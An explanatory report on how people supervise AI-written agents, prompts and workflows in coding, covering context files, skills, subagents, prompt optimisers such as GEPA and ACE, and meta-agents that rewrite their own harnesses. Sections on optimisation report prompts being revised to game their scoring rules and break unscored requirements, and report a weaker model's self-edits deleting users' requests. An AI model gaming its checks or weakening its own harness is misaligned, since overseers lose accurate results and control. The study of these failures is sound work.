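# Human supervision of AI-generated agents, prompts and workflows in software engineering

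## What do AI systems now write besides program code?

A large language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces new text in response to its input. Software engineers have used these models for several years to write program code. They now also write material for AI systems to use: instructions, tools, scripts that start other AI systems, and definitions of those systems. A *generated artefact* is anything an AI system writes that later steers or equips an AI system. Engineers read some of these artefacts before using them and let others run after a glance or no check.

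### The parts of a coding agent

An *agent* is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, calling tools and reading the results. A *tool* is a function the agent can call, such as running a command or querying a database. A *coding agent* reads files, edits them and runs commands in a code repository, the folder where a team keeps a program and the history of its changes. A *prompt* is the text that tells a model what to do. If an engineer types the prompt "find out why the login test fails", the agent may take five or fifty steps, such as opening the test, running it, reading the error message, changing a line and running the test again, before it reports back.

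A model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that turns it into an agent: its prompts, tools, memory, permissions and control loop. When the model's output contains a request to run a command, the harness checks whether the permissions allow it, runs it and passes the output back to the model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, calls the underlying model stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between calls except what the harness supplies. Anything an agent needs to know later must therefore be saved somewhere the harness can load it, such as a file. The survey distinguishes the harness a vendor supplies from what agents make for themselves while working, such as temporary tools, executable workflows and reusable skills, which it describes as relatively underexplored.

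### One nightly job, six artefacts

Suppose a team's automated tests run every night and a few dozen fail. Some failures come from real bugs. Others come from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code, or from problems in the test environment, such as a database that was down. An engineer who is tired of sorting the failures by hand asks her coding agent to set up a job that does it before she arrives. The job is invented, but its details mostly follow Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

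The agent first writes in the repository's *context file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read as standing instructions. It notes the command that runs the tests and adds that tests in the payments folder often fail for no reason. The file stays until somebody changes it, and the coding agents that her colleagues start in the repository will read it too, whatever their task. The remark about payments is wrong. Those tests failed twice in one week because of an outage. Three months later, an agent repairing the payments code sees a test fail and carries on because of the remark. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four coding agents on real repository tasks with and without context files and found that the agents follow the instructions in them well. This makes a wrong instruction more harmful, whether or not the files improve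 the work.

The sorting method goes into a *skill*, a folder of written instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Under this skill, the agent reruns each failed test three times and labels it flaky if any rerun passes. A skill lasts as long as a context file, but fewer agents load it, so a mistake in this one affects only the sorting. This rule is also mistaken, because a test that catches a real bug will pass some of the time if the bug appears only when two operations overlap. The agent will then label that test flaky night after night.

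Thirty long logs would crowd the model's *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. So the agent defines a *subagent*, an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* first suggests having Claude write the definition. The file opens with a name, a description, a list of permitted tools and a choice of model, followed by the subagent's own prompt. The main agent uses the description to decide when to hand over work, the harness enforces the tool list, and the subagent receives the prompt. A subagent may run for a few minutes, but its definition stays on disk, and Claude Code usually picks up edits within seconds. Omitting a setting can be a serious mistake. An earlier version of Anthropic's instructions explained that a subagent inherits all tools if the choice of tools is left blank, so a subagent meant only to read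 logs could also edit files and run commands.

The agent connects the steps by writing a *workflow*, a set order of steps, branches and loops that one or more agents carry out. In Claude Code, this can be a JavaScript program that Claude writes and a separate runtime executes. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that the script then determines which step runs next, which the model would otherwise decide turn by turn, and that one run can involve dozens to hundreds of agents. The nightly script gets a list of failed tests, starts one subagent for each, collects the labels and writes a summary. If the engineer saves the script in the project, everyone who copies the repository gets it too. Anthropic's sample script ends with a line that discards empty results, including those of any subagent that stalled on every attempt. The same line in the nightly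 script would silently drop the failures that no subagent finished labeling, and the engineer would see a shorter list and think fewer tests had failed.

The subagents also need logs from the test server, and the summary has to reach the team's issue tracker. The agent configures two tool connections for this through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The harness reads the configuration, and the model receives the names and descriptions of each service's tools. A connection lasts until someone removes it or its access key expires. If the key grants write access when read access would have been enough, a faulty sorting run can close or alter tickets, and so can any other agent that shares the connection.

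The last artefact is a schedule, a single line that starts the job at two each morning. A timer program reads it, not a model. It will keep starting the job after the engineer leaves, unless someone removes it. If the tests grow slower and finish at half past two, the job will sort the previous night's failures and produce a list that looks normal.

### Why these artefacts are harder to check than code

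Compilers reject some errors in code, tests catch others, and scanning programs look for known weaknesses. *Generative AI in Software Engineering*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, notes that requirements, architecture descriptions and similar documents do not "fail to compile", and that no test suite directly validates their content. The paper is about documents for people as much as for machines, but the point also applies to a skill or a context file. A harness can check the form of such a file, but it can't detect a false statement in it, such as a claim that the payments tests fail for no reason.

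Workflow scripts are part code and part prose. An engineer can test the loop in the nightly script like any other code, and Claude Code will not start a subagent if it can prove that the required output format contradicts itself. The prompts inside the script are still ordinary sentences, with the same weakness as those in a skill.

Instructions for AI models are hard to review because a reader can't easily predict how a model will act on them in tasks that nobody has thought of yet. A flawed instruction shows its effect only in the model's later behaviour, which varies from run to run. Fraunhofer IESE notes that a small change in a prompt, a tool or the model version can change behaviour a great deal, and that failures are often hard to reproduce. Length is rarely the obstacle. The context files in the 12 repositories from which Gloaguen and colleagues built their benchmark averaged 641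 words, which takes a few minutes to read.

A short trial can easily miss an intermittent fault. Suppose the three-reruns rule causes a bad label on one night in twenty, independently each time. An engineer who tries the job on three nights before trusting it has a 0.95³, or about 86%, chance of seeing no error. She would need 59 trial nights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Over a year of nightly runs, she should expect about 18 bad nights. Trying a skill once is still worthwhile, partly because a fault that appears on every run is much easier to find.

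The other difficulty is that a bad sentence in a context file can affect every task in which an agent loads the file, including tasks with no visible connection to the person who added it. A bug in a function is easier to follow, because it harms the parts of a program that call the function, and an engineer can usually trace those calls. When the payments repair goes wrong, the changes that the colleague is reviewing include the faulty payments code but not the remark that led to it, which was written three months earlier in another file.

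### From hand-written prompts to prompts that programs write

In 2022 most people who used a language model typed the prompt themselves and had little use for it after the conversation ended. As agents took on longer tasks, teams began to keep their instructions in files. Gloaguen and colleagues date the formal introduction of these context files to August 2025 and cite the AGENTS.md project's count of more than 60,000 public repositories that include one. Skills also appeared in 2025. Many harnesses also added a built-in command that has the agent examine a repository and write its first context file.

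The same thing happened with subagents. Anthropic previously recommended generating a definition with Claude and then customising it. In the current instructions, the user makes a plain-language request to Claude, then opens the file and confirms that its settings match the request.

By 2026, programs had started to prompt AI models. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts, written by Claude, that run tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel within one session. In the sample script mentioned above, which a model wrote after a person asked for an audit, one subagent returns a list of files. For each file, the script inserts the file's name into a sentence about auditing it for missing authentication checks, then sends that sentence to a new subagent as its prompt. In Claude Code's automatic mode, where a classifier reviews agents' actions in place of a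 person, a prompt that a script sends to a subagent does not count as a request from the user.

Data on how many people use agents is easier to find than data on how much of the agents' instructions other agents wrote. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a November study of developers who use coding agents, cites two adoption figures from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers: 31% of developers in 2025, and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. The first adds the shares of the 31,877 respondents to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) who said they used AI agents at work daily (14.1%), weekly (9%), and monthly or less often (7.8%). The question covered work of any kind, "development or otherwise", and defined agents as autonomous software that can operate with minimal or no direct human intervention, which is a broader category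 than coding agents.

The 59% comes from Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a poll of about 1,100 developers and other working professionals. Most of the rise was in daily use, which went from 14% to 37%. The rise is believable, but its exact size is less certain because the two groups of respondents differ and neither is a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part.

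*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a larger survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, which used quotas and weights to make the results more representative. Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced in the previous month. On average, they estimated that agents had fully generated about 47% of it, though only around 22% of developers put the agents' share above 80%. The developers answered from memory, and JetBrains calculated the averages from broad answer bands. Its averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%. Neither these figures nor the Stack Overflow adoption figures measure how many of the surrounding prompts, skills and scripts agents wrote.

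### Three things a person can check

*Partial supervision* means that people check some of what an AI system makes or does and let the rest through. This ranges from an engineer who reads everything except the test logs to one who reads only the final summary. Some human involvement is still the norm, since 63% of respondents in Stack Overflow's April poll said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. That figure doesn't show what they check, and there are at least three things they could check.

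A person can check the artefact before anything uses it. In the nightly job, this means reading the skill and asking whether three reruns are enough to call a test flaky. A correction at this stage improves every later run. However, the reader has to foresee problems from the instructions, and it is hard to predict that a log will make a subagent stall.

A person can check an agent's actions by watching it work or through *action approval*, which means deciding whether to allow a step the agent asks to take. Wu and colleagues distinguish this from reviewing code the agent has written. A reviewer looks at a finished change and can return to it later, while someone approving an action has to predict its effects before it happens, often in the middle of a task. Those effects may never appear in the code. For example, a command can delete data, and an agent that reads the wrong file can expose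 a password.

A person can also check the result, which is usually the changed code for a programming task and the morning list for the nightly job. The engineer can then notice that a test she knows to be sound is labeled "flaky". She can't notice a failure that the script dropped unless she compares the list with the test server's count. She also can't tell from a correct list whether a subagent read a password file during the job.

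The nightly job also shows how a standing permission can replace approval of each launch. When the engineer first tries the workflow at her desk, in a mode that asks for approval, Claude Code shows her the planned phases and offers to run the script, display it or cancel. At two in the morning, the timer starts Claude Code in its non-interactive mode, where this prompt never appears. Anthropic lists several ways to let the workflow start without the prompt, including a permission rule that names the workflow. If she adds that rule, it covers every later launch under that name, even after a colleague or an agent has edited the script.

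## How does an AI system write and improve a prompt?

In the nightly job, the coding agent wrote each prompt once from the engineer's request, and nobody tested the prompts before the job began. *Prompt optimisation* adds that test. A program has a language model write several versions of a prompt, runs each version on tasks with known answers, scores the outputs and has the model revise the versions that do well. When the program stops, the engineer receives the highest-scoring prompt.

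### A search with a score

*Simplicity Goes Far* (2026), an audit of prompt optimisers, states the problem formally. In slightly simplified notation, the program looks for

p* = arg max_p E[ μ(Φ(x; p), m) ], using at most B runs.

Φ is the AI system, p is its prompt and x is a task, such as labeling the log of a failed test. The system's output is Φ(x; p). The scoring rule μ compares it with m, the information needed to judge it (here the correct label), and returns a number between 0 and 1. E is the average score over all tasks of the kind the system will be given, and "arg max" means the prompt with the highest average. A run is one attempt at one task plus its scoring, and B is the budget. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed.

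The program can't compute a prompt's average score on future tasks, so it works with a sample. It uses training tasks to revise prompts and validation tasks to compare them. Researchers then test the best prompt on *held-out tasks*, which the search did not use. The best prompt's validation score tends to be too high, partly because it may have beaten the many other candidates by luck.

People still supply the tasks, the scoring rule, the budget and a starting prompt, which can be a single line. For the nightly job, the engineer might collect 200 old failures, look up what caused each one, and award one point for each correct label. This could easily take longer than writing the prompt by hand. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) tried to reduce this work. A model compares the outputs of two prompts against plain-language criteria, which a person still has to write, and another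 model revises the losing prompt. Over nine reasoning tasks, mean accuracy was 87.5% with labeled training examples and 83.9% without them.

### Early methods

Automatic Prompt Engineer (Zhou et al., 2022) has a model propose a batch of instructions, then ranks them by score. OPRO (2023) repeats this in a cycle, giving the model earlier prompts and their scores so that it can propose new ones. DSPy (2023) extends the idea from single prompts to programs that call a model several times. The engineer specifies each call's inputs and outputs, and DSPy builds the prompts. Its optimiser, MIPRO (2024), proposes instructions and sets of worked examples for each call, then uses a statistical model of the scores so far to choose which combination to try next.

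These methods learn mostly from scores. A score of 0 shows that a prompt failed but not why. The record of the run often shows the reason, such as a compiler error or a search for the wrong thing.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built an optimiser called GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, around those records. GEPA first scores the starting prompt on every validation task. It then picks a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs it on a small batch of training tasks (three in the paper's experiments). For each task it saves the input, the model's reasoning, any tool calls, the output and the score. It also saves written feedback from the scorer, such as an error message or a list of the documents the system failed to find.

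A model then reads the current prompt and these records and writes a new prompt. Its standing instructions are to include any specialised facts about the task, because the system may not have them later, and any strategy that worked and seems to generalise. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the prompt after only a few runs. Otherwise, it scores the prompt on all the validation tasks and adds it to the pool. If a system has several prompts, GEPA revises one at a time. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on the validation tasks.

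The other important choice is which candidate to revise next. Suppose GEPA is improving the prompt for labeling failed tests and has three candidates in its pool. Candidate A contains the rule that a test is flaky if any of three reruns passes. Candidate B contains an instruction to check the log for two operations that change the same data at once. Candidate C is a vaguer version of A. Each validation task is a batch of ten old failures of one kind, scored by the share the model labels correctly. The numbers are invented.

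| Candidate | Ordinary bugs | Flaky tests | Outages | Overlapping operations | Average | Can GEPA revise it next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.70 | Yes, best on three tasks |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.9** | 0.60 | Yes, best on one task |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.625 | No, best on none |

GEPA drops C, even though its average is higher than B's, because A does at least as well on every task. It then picks one of the survivors at random. Each survivor's chance is proportional to the number of tasks it leads, so A has a three in four chance and B has one in four. Researchers call the set of survivors a *Pareto front*.

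A program that kept only the prompt with the best average would discard B, including the one instruction that catches most bugs from overlapping operations. It might then revise A many times without finding that instruction again. GEPA will sometimes give the model B to revise, and the model can then see how B mislabeled the outages and add a rule for them. If the revised prompt scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, its average of 0.825 is higher than A's. GEPA would never return B itself to the engineer, because it picks the final prompt by average score.

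Agrawal and colleagues tested this selection rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score rose by 12.44 points under the rule and by 6.05 points when the program always revised the candidate with the highest average score.

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a search for a prompt for solving competition mathematics problems. The first revision contained instructions to give only the final answer, in a box, and to prefer exact values to decimals. The second added a format for multiple-choice answers and was eventually selected, with a validation score of 0.9185, compared with 0.859 for the one-line starting prompt. Two other proposals failed on their small batches. A last candidate scored 0.912 and stayed available for revision because it did best on some of the tasks.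 The search took 445 runs.

### How much GEPA gains

Agrawal and colleagues used six benchmarks. Two require facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA and HoVer), two contain mathematics problems (AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math), one consists of precise formatting instructions (IFBench), and one involves rewriting private requests so that they reveal nothing personal (PUPA). With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average held-out score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, the current version of MIPRO, reached 58.7. GEPA's HotpotQA score rose by 31 points, which accounts for over 40% of its average gain. The GEPA searches with this model cost $86 in total.

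GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 after 24,000 runs per benchmark, though it beat GEPA on AIME-2025. The paper's claim of up to 35 times fewer runs is based on IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GEPA's full searches used 3,936 runs on average, about a sixth as many as GRPO, and most of them were for validation.

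None of the six benchmarks involves work in a code repository. The nearest evidence is a preliminary experiment in which GPT-4o wrote low-level programs for an AMD chip. Its programs used an average of 4.25% of the chip's vector capacity when it received up to ten rounds of error messages, and 30.52% with GEPA. However, GEPA optimised the prompts on the same tasks that the experiment scored, and its feedback included passages from technical manuals. This is useful for making those particular programs run fast, but the results don't show how well the prompts would work for new ones.

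Results from 2026 are more mixed. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models and gained 5.6 and 7.6 percentage points on 250 mathematics problems. They gained nothing on HotpotQA, where one model did slightly worse with the new prompt and the search returned the starting prompt for the other. GEPA probably helped more in the original HotpotQA experiment because there was more room for improvement. The system in that experiment had to find the articles itself and began at 38%, whereas these models received the relevant paragraphs and scored about 0.82 (on a measure that gives partial credit) with one line of instructions. Part of the mathematics gain came from matching the format of the answer key, which turned some near misses into correct answers.

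*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a search of about 8,000 runs that found no instruction better than the original. GEPA doesn't always beat other optimisers, either. When Singhal and colleagues compared optimisers on nine tasks with GPT-4o, GEPA averaged 87.0%, behind MIPROv2 at 87.3% and their own PrefPO at 87.5%.

### Adding lessons instead of rewriting

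GEPA has a model rewrite the whole prompt at each revision, which can lose useful material. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from another method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model keeps rewriting its own notes as it works through tasks. After 60 steps, the notes held 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. This single case does not show how often such losses occur.

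The ACE method keeps a list of short entries. Each holds one lesson, such as a strategy or a common mistake, with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. A language model fills three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks the entries that helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the record of that attempt. The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so the other entries keep their exact wording. Another step compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates.

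Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated email, file and other applications. ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4, compared with 46.4 for GEPA, and used 357 runs to GEPA's 1,434. When the Reflector had no access to correct answers and relied on signals such as whether the code ran, ACE still reached 57.2.

ACE did less well without such signals. On a test of labeling items in financial documents, it raised the score by 7.6 points when it had the correct answers and by 0.4 when it didn't. When it learned during the test, without answers, it lowered the score by 3.4 points. The nightly job would give it a misleading signal, because a passing rerun looks like proof that a test is flaky. Wrong lessons can also stay for a long time. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) notes that ACE merges similar entries but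 doesn't actively delete old ones.

A newer method also lets the model change the procedure. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), one process revises the instructions for building a context while an agent follows them. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE, which needed 4.8 times as many runs. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 tokens to 86,000, about the length of a book. Other systems extend the search to the whole harness.

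### What the supervisor receives

The starting prompt for PUPA in the GEPA paper has two sentences. The last version printed in the paper has roughly 800 words, with numbered guidance on sensitive data, a list of pitfalls and a summary. Although it forbids the model to repeat anyone's name, it includes a person's full name as an example of what to remove, apparently left over from a training task. An engineer who skimmed the prompt could easily miss the name, which would then reach everyone who received a copy.

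Prompts often grow longer during optimization, sometimes for little gain. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a model reviews another agent's tool calls. GEPA expanded the reviewer's prompt from 358 to 1,599 tokens, which improved results on the two measures by 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the longer prompt raised total token use by 63%, even though the model wrote shorter answers and finished sooner. MIPROv2's prompts can be longer still, because they include worked examples.

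The prompt rarely gives a reason for a clause. GEPA records which candidate each prompt came from, so an engineer can find the revision that introduced a sentence. But one revision often changes many sentences, and the score reflects their combined effect. To test one sentence, she could delete it and score the prompt again, but with the 300 validation tasks GEPA used for HotpotQA, that takes 300 runs per sentence. ACE's entries are easier to inspect one at a time, and their counts give at least a rough idea of which ones help.

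It can be hard to tell how a sentence in a prompt affects a model just by reading it. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA look for harmless-seeming additions that lower the score instead of raising it. It added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a short prompt for AIME-2025, and GPT-5 Mini's accuracy dropped from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its responses by copying the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving an answer. A reviewer would probably have found the trivia pointless but left it in.

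Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 revisions by DSPy's optimiser. On tasks that require a sequence of steps, revisions that added redundant or irrelevant material gained about 6 points less accuracy than other revisions, and those that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning gained about 6 points more. Of 60 associations, only these two remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. A model rated the prompts' features, and the optimiser chose its revisions in response to earlier results, so the figures don't establish that the wording caused the differences.

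A prompt may also stop helping when the team changes its model. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a prompt that GEPA had optimised for DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than hand-written prompts on both benchmarks when used with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and on one of them when used with GLM 5. However, Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. It is safer to test the prompt again after any change of model.

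### When the scoring rule omits something

Suppose 180 of the engineer's 200 old failures were flaky. A prompt that labels every failure flaky scores 0.9 but misses all 20 of the others. She cares far more about a missed bug than about a wasted look at a flaky test, but her scoring rule counts both errors equally. A search for better prompts can exploit this weakness even if no model detects it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a search on the scorer's mistakes.

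Singhal and colleagues found that some optimised prompts had changed the task to make it easier to pass. One changed a request for at least 50 sentences to exactly 65. A model acting as judge flagged 86% of the prompts from TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts using a model's written criticism, and 37% of those from PrefPO. The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the comparison between the two methods is more informative than either rate alone.

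Han and Kim (2026) tested the question in their title, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, using hypotheses fixed in advance. Their starting prompt for HotpotQA told the model to return only an object in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. It also required valid citations, a short answer and an admission when the text didn't contain the answer. The scoring rule checked only whether the answer was correct. The optimiser GEPA raised accuracy from 19.3% to 53.6%, and MIPROv2 and TextGrad also made large gains. But the share of responses that broke the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, depending on the optimiser.

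The new prompts led the model to reason in writing before it produced the JSON object, and the experiment cut off every response at 200 tokens, so between 14% and 47% of responses ended before any answer appeared. The model hadn't become worse at citing. Comparing the old and new prompts would have given a supervisor little warning, because the key phrase of each requirement remained in 61 of 63 cases. The large effects came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on one dataset. Responses to the starting prompt also broke the format rule over 90% of the time, though mostly by adding a wrapper that a program can strip.

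One safeguard is to keep a new prompt only if it beats the old one on validation tasks, as *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) does in its multi-agent experiments. This blocks useless revisions, but it relies on the same score, so it can't detect violations of a requirement that the score omits. Han and Kim tried two stricter filters. The first rejected any prompt that broke an unscored requirement more often than the original did. On HotpotQA, it rejected every optimised candidate, and the accuracy gain disappeared. The second gave zero to any output that broke a requirement. Under that rule, GEPA's share of strictly valid JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but its accuracy fell by 6 points, while MIPROv2 kept the starting prompt.

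Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens worked better than either filter. Every response then contained a readable answer, the citation problem disappeared and accuracy rose further, although many responses still put reasoning before the JSON. Han and Kim found the cause by examining the 1,629 unreadable outputs, which were all exactly 200 tokens long.

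## How does an AI system design another agent?

A prompt optimiser couldn't have changed the response limit that Han and Kim raised, because the limit is a setting in the harness, the program around the model. A *meta-agent*, an AI system that designs another agent, can change such settings because it writes or edits the harness. It can also add a tool, change what the agent remembers between steps, or make the agent run the tests before it stops.

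### Propose, run, score, repeat

Most meta-agents work in a loop:

1. People supply a set of tasks, a scoring rule, a model and one or more simple starting agents.
2. The meta-agent looks at earlier agents and their scores, then writes a new agent as a program.
3. An evaluation program runs the new agent on the tasks and scores its outputs.
4. The evaluation program stores the agent's code and score and, in some systems, a record of everything the agent did.
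5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the budget runs out, and the engineer receives the agent with the best score.

For the nightly job, one candidate might give each log to a single subagent, as the current workflow does. Another might have two subagents label each log separately and call a third when they disagree. The loop would run both on the engineer's 200 old failures and compare the scores.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) introduced an early version called Meta Agent Search. The meta-agent describes a new idea in words, implements it as one function, and reviews the design twice to check that it is new. If the code crashes during evaluation, the meta-agent gets up to five attempts to repair it. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), El, Yuksekgonul and Zou ran this kind of search on four question-answering benchmarks. The agents it found averaged 52.2 points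 out of 100 on held-out questions, compared with 49.0 for the best of seven hand-designed agents.

*AFlow* (2024) arranges the candidates in a tree where each node is a complete workflow. The program picks a node, has a model revise that workflow, and stores the new version beneath the old one along with the revision's result. It can also return to the blank template in any round, which helps when every branch has stopped improving. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search of up to 20 rounds cost about $44. The resulting Python script has a model draft an answer, refine it and verify it.

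The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies the loop to coding agents that edit their own code. The system tests its changes, whereas the Gödel machine it is named after, a theoretical AI, looks for changes to itself that it can prove are improvements. The Darwin Godel Machine also keeps an archive of agents, so a later change can start from an older agent. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, note that this system and a successor rewrote their own file-editing tools to locate each edit by line. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a task.

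### What a meta-agent learns from earlier designs

The loop is based on the assumption that a meta-agent will design better agents after seeing earlier ones. El and colleagues tested this by changing what the meta-agent saw before each new design. In each search, GPT-4o designed 30 agents, which ran on the older GPT-3.5. They averaged each result over three searches.

| What the meta-agent sees | Best agent on the search tasks | Same agent on held-out tasks |
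|---|---|---|
| All earlier designs | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting agents | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best agents so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

Meta Agent Search shows the meta-agent every earlier design, which worked worse than having it ignore all the designs it had discovered. Showing it only the best designs gave the highest score on the search tasks, but this small advantage disappeared on held-out tasks.

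The designed agents also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, especially when the meta-agent worked from the best designs so far. This limits what a team could gain by keeping several agents and sending each question to the most suitable one. Depending on the method, 94% to 96% of the search questions were answered correctly by at least one of its 90 agents. Those percentages likely overstate the possible gain, because two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and among 90 agents one will often pick the right option by luck.

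*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the meta-agent much more evidence and lets it choose what to read. The meta-agent is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Each candidate harness has a folder with its code, scores and the full records of its runs, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far too many for a context window, so the meta-agent searches the folders with ordinary commands and opens the files it needs. In one search it read a median of 82 files per round, split about equally between code and run records. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

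Access to the run records made a large difference in a text-classification experiment. The median candidate scored 50.0 on the search tasks when the meta-agent could read the records, 34.6 when it had only code and scores, and 34.9 when it had code, scores and summaries written by a model. A summary can leave out the line of a log that explains a failure.

Another search shows how the meta-agent used the records. The meta-agent started from Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness that solved 64.4% of the 89 difficult command-line tasks in TerminalBench-2 in this search. Its first two candidates each fixed a suspected bug and also told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the meta-agent identified the cleanup instruction as a change common to both and inferred that agents were deleting files they still needed. It restored the old prompt but kept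 the bug fixes, and the score rose to 63.3%.

Three more attempts failed. In the seventh round, the meta-agent left the existing code unchanged and added a step that runs before the agent starts. A command lists the contents of the working folder, the installed programming languages and the available memory, and the harness puts the list in the first prompt. This takes about 80 lines of code and saves the agent two to four exploratory steps. The resulting harness was the best candidate so far, and the new step became the main addition in the final version.

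Both teams gave a meta-agent its full history, with opposite results. One likely reason is that El and colleagues put every design into the prompt with only its scores, while Lee and colleagues' meta-agent could look up why a particular run had failed. The other likely reason is the model, since Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. No experiment has separated the two explanations, though the comparison with summaries suggests that the run records matter a lot even with a strong model.

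### Accepting only small changes that break nothing

Meta-Harness allows any change, including a complete rewrite. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more cautious approach, the model that runs the agent proposes small edits to its own harness. Each round has three stages.

In the first stage, the system finds the agent's weaknesses by running it on a set of tasks and grouping the failures by cause. For example, two runs may both time out, one because the agent kept repeating a failed command and the other because it explored the repository without writing anything. These runs go into separate groups because they need different repairs.

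In the second stage, the model receives the groups, a list of the parts of the harness it may edit, and summaries of earlier attempts. It writes several different edits, each as small as possible and aimed at one cause, and notes what each should improve and what it might break.

The third stage tests every edit on two sets of tasks. The model has seen the failures from set A but never sees any results from set B. If Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes in the number of tasks passed, the system accepts an edit only when

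Δ_A ≥ 0, Δ_B ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

An edit that gains five tasks in set A and loses one in set B therefore fails, even though the total rises by four. If several edits pass, the system merges them and starts the next round from the result.

The accepted edits suited each model's typical behavior. MiniMax M2.5 often ended without producing the required file, so its harness gained an instruction to create a first version early and a warning after 50 tool messages. The harness for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained a rule against retrying a failed command unchanged, and the one for GLM-5 gained an instruction to make environment changes persist across commands.

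All three models scored higher on both sets in all three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug reports from code repositories, Qwen's overall pass rate rose from 19.5% to 41.5% and GLM-5's from 52.0% to 55.5%. The largest gain was GLM-5's on AppWorld, from 44.4% to 85.0%.

Results on set B help determine which edits are kept, so it works as a validation set, although Zhang and colleagues call it held-out. The acceptance rule also blocks most declines, so nine improvements out of nine are less surprising. Some of the gains are tiny, such as GLM-5's rise on set B of SWE-bench Verified from 48.5% to 50.0%, which is one more success in 66 attempts.

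Without this kind of test, a model can make its own harness worse. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), models also edited their own harnesses, but a new version only had to run properly and stay within a limit on added lines. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 had gained about 5 points on held-out tasks from five benchmarks, while GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, had lost 9.2.

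Luna had added code that deleted old messages when the conversation got long. In tasks that involve a user, the code also deleted the user's requests, so the agent kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna treated the longer runs as useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 to 48,000 characters over three rounds. Comparing each version with the previous one on a few of these interactive tasks would probably have exposed the problem.

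### An agent built for real repositories

Meta used a meta-agent to build a coding agent for large repositories. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer starts with a plain description of the agent they want, such as one that sorts test failures in the company's shared repository. The meta-agent replies with a form for specifying which code the agent will cover, what speed and safety limits apply, which tools it may use, and which tasks should test it.

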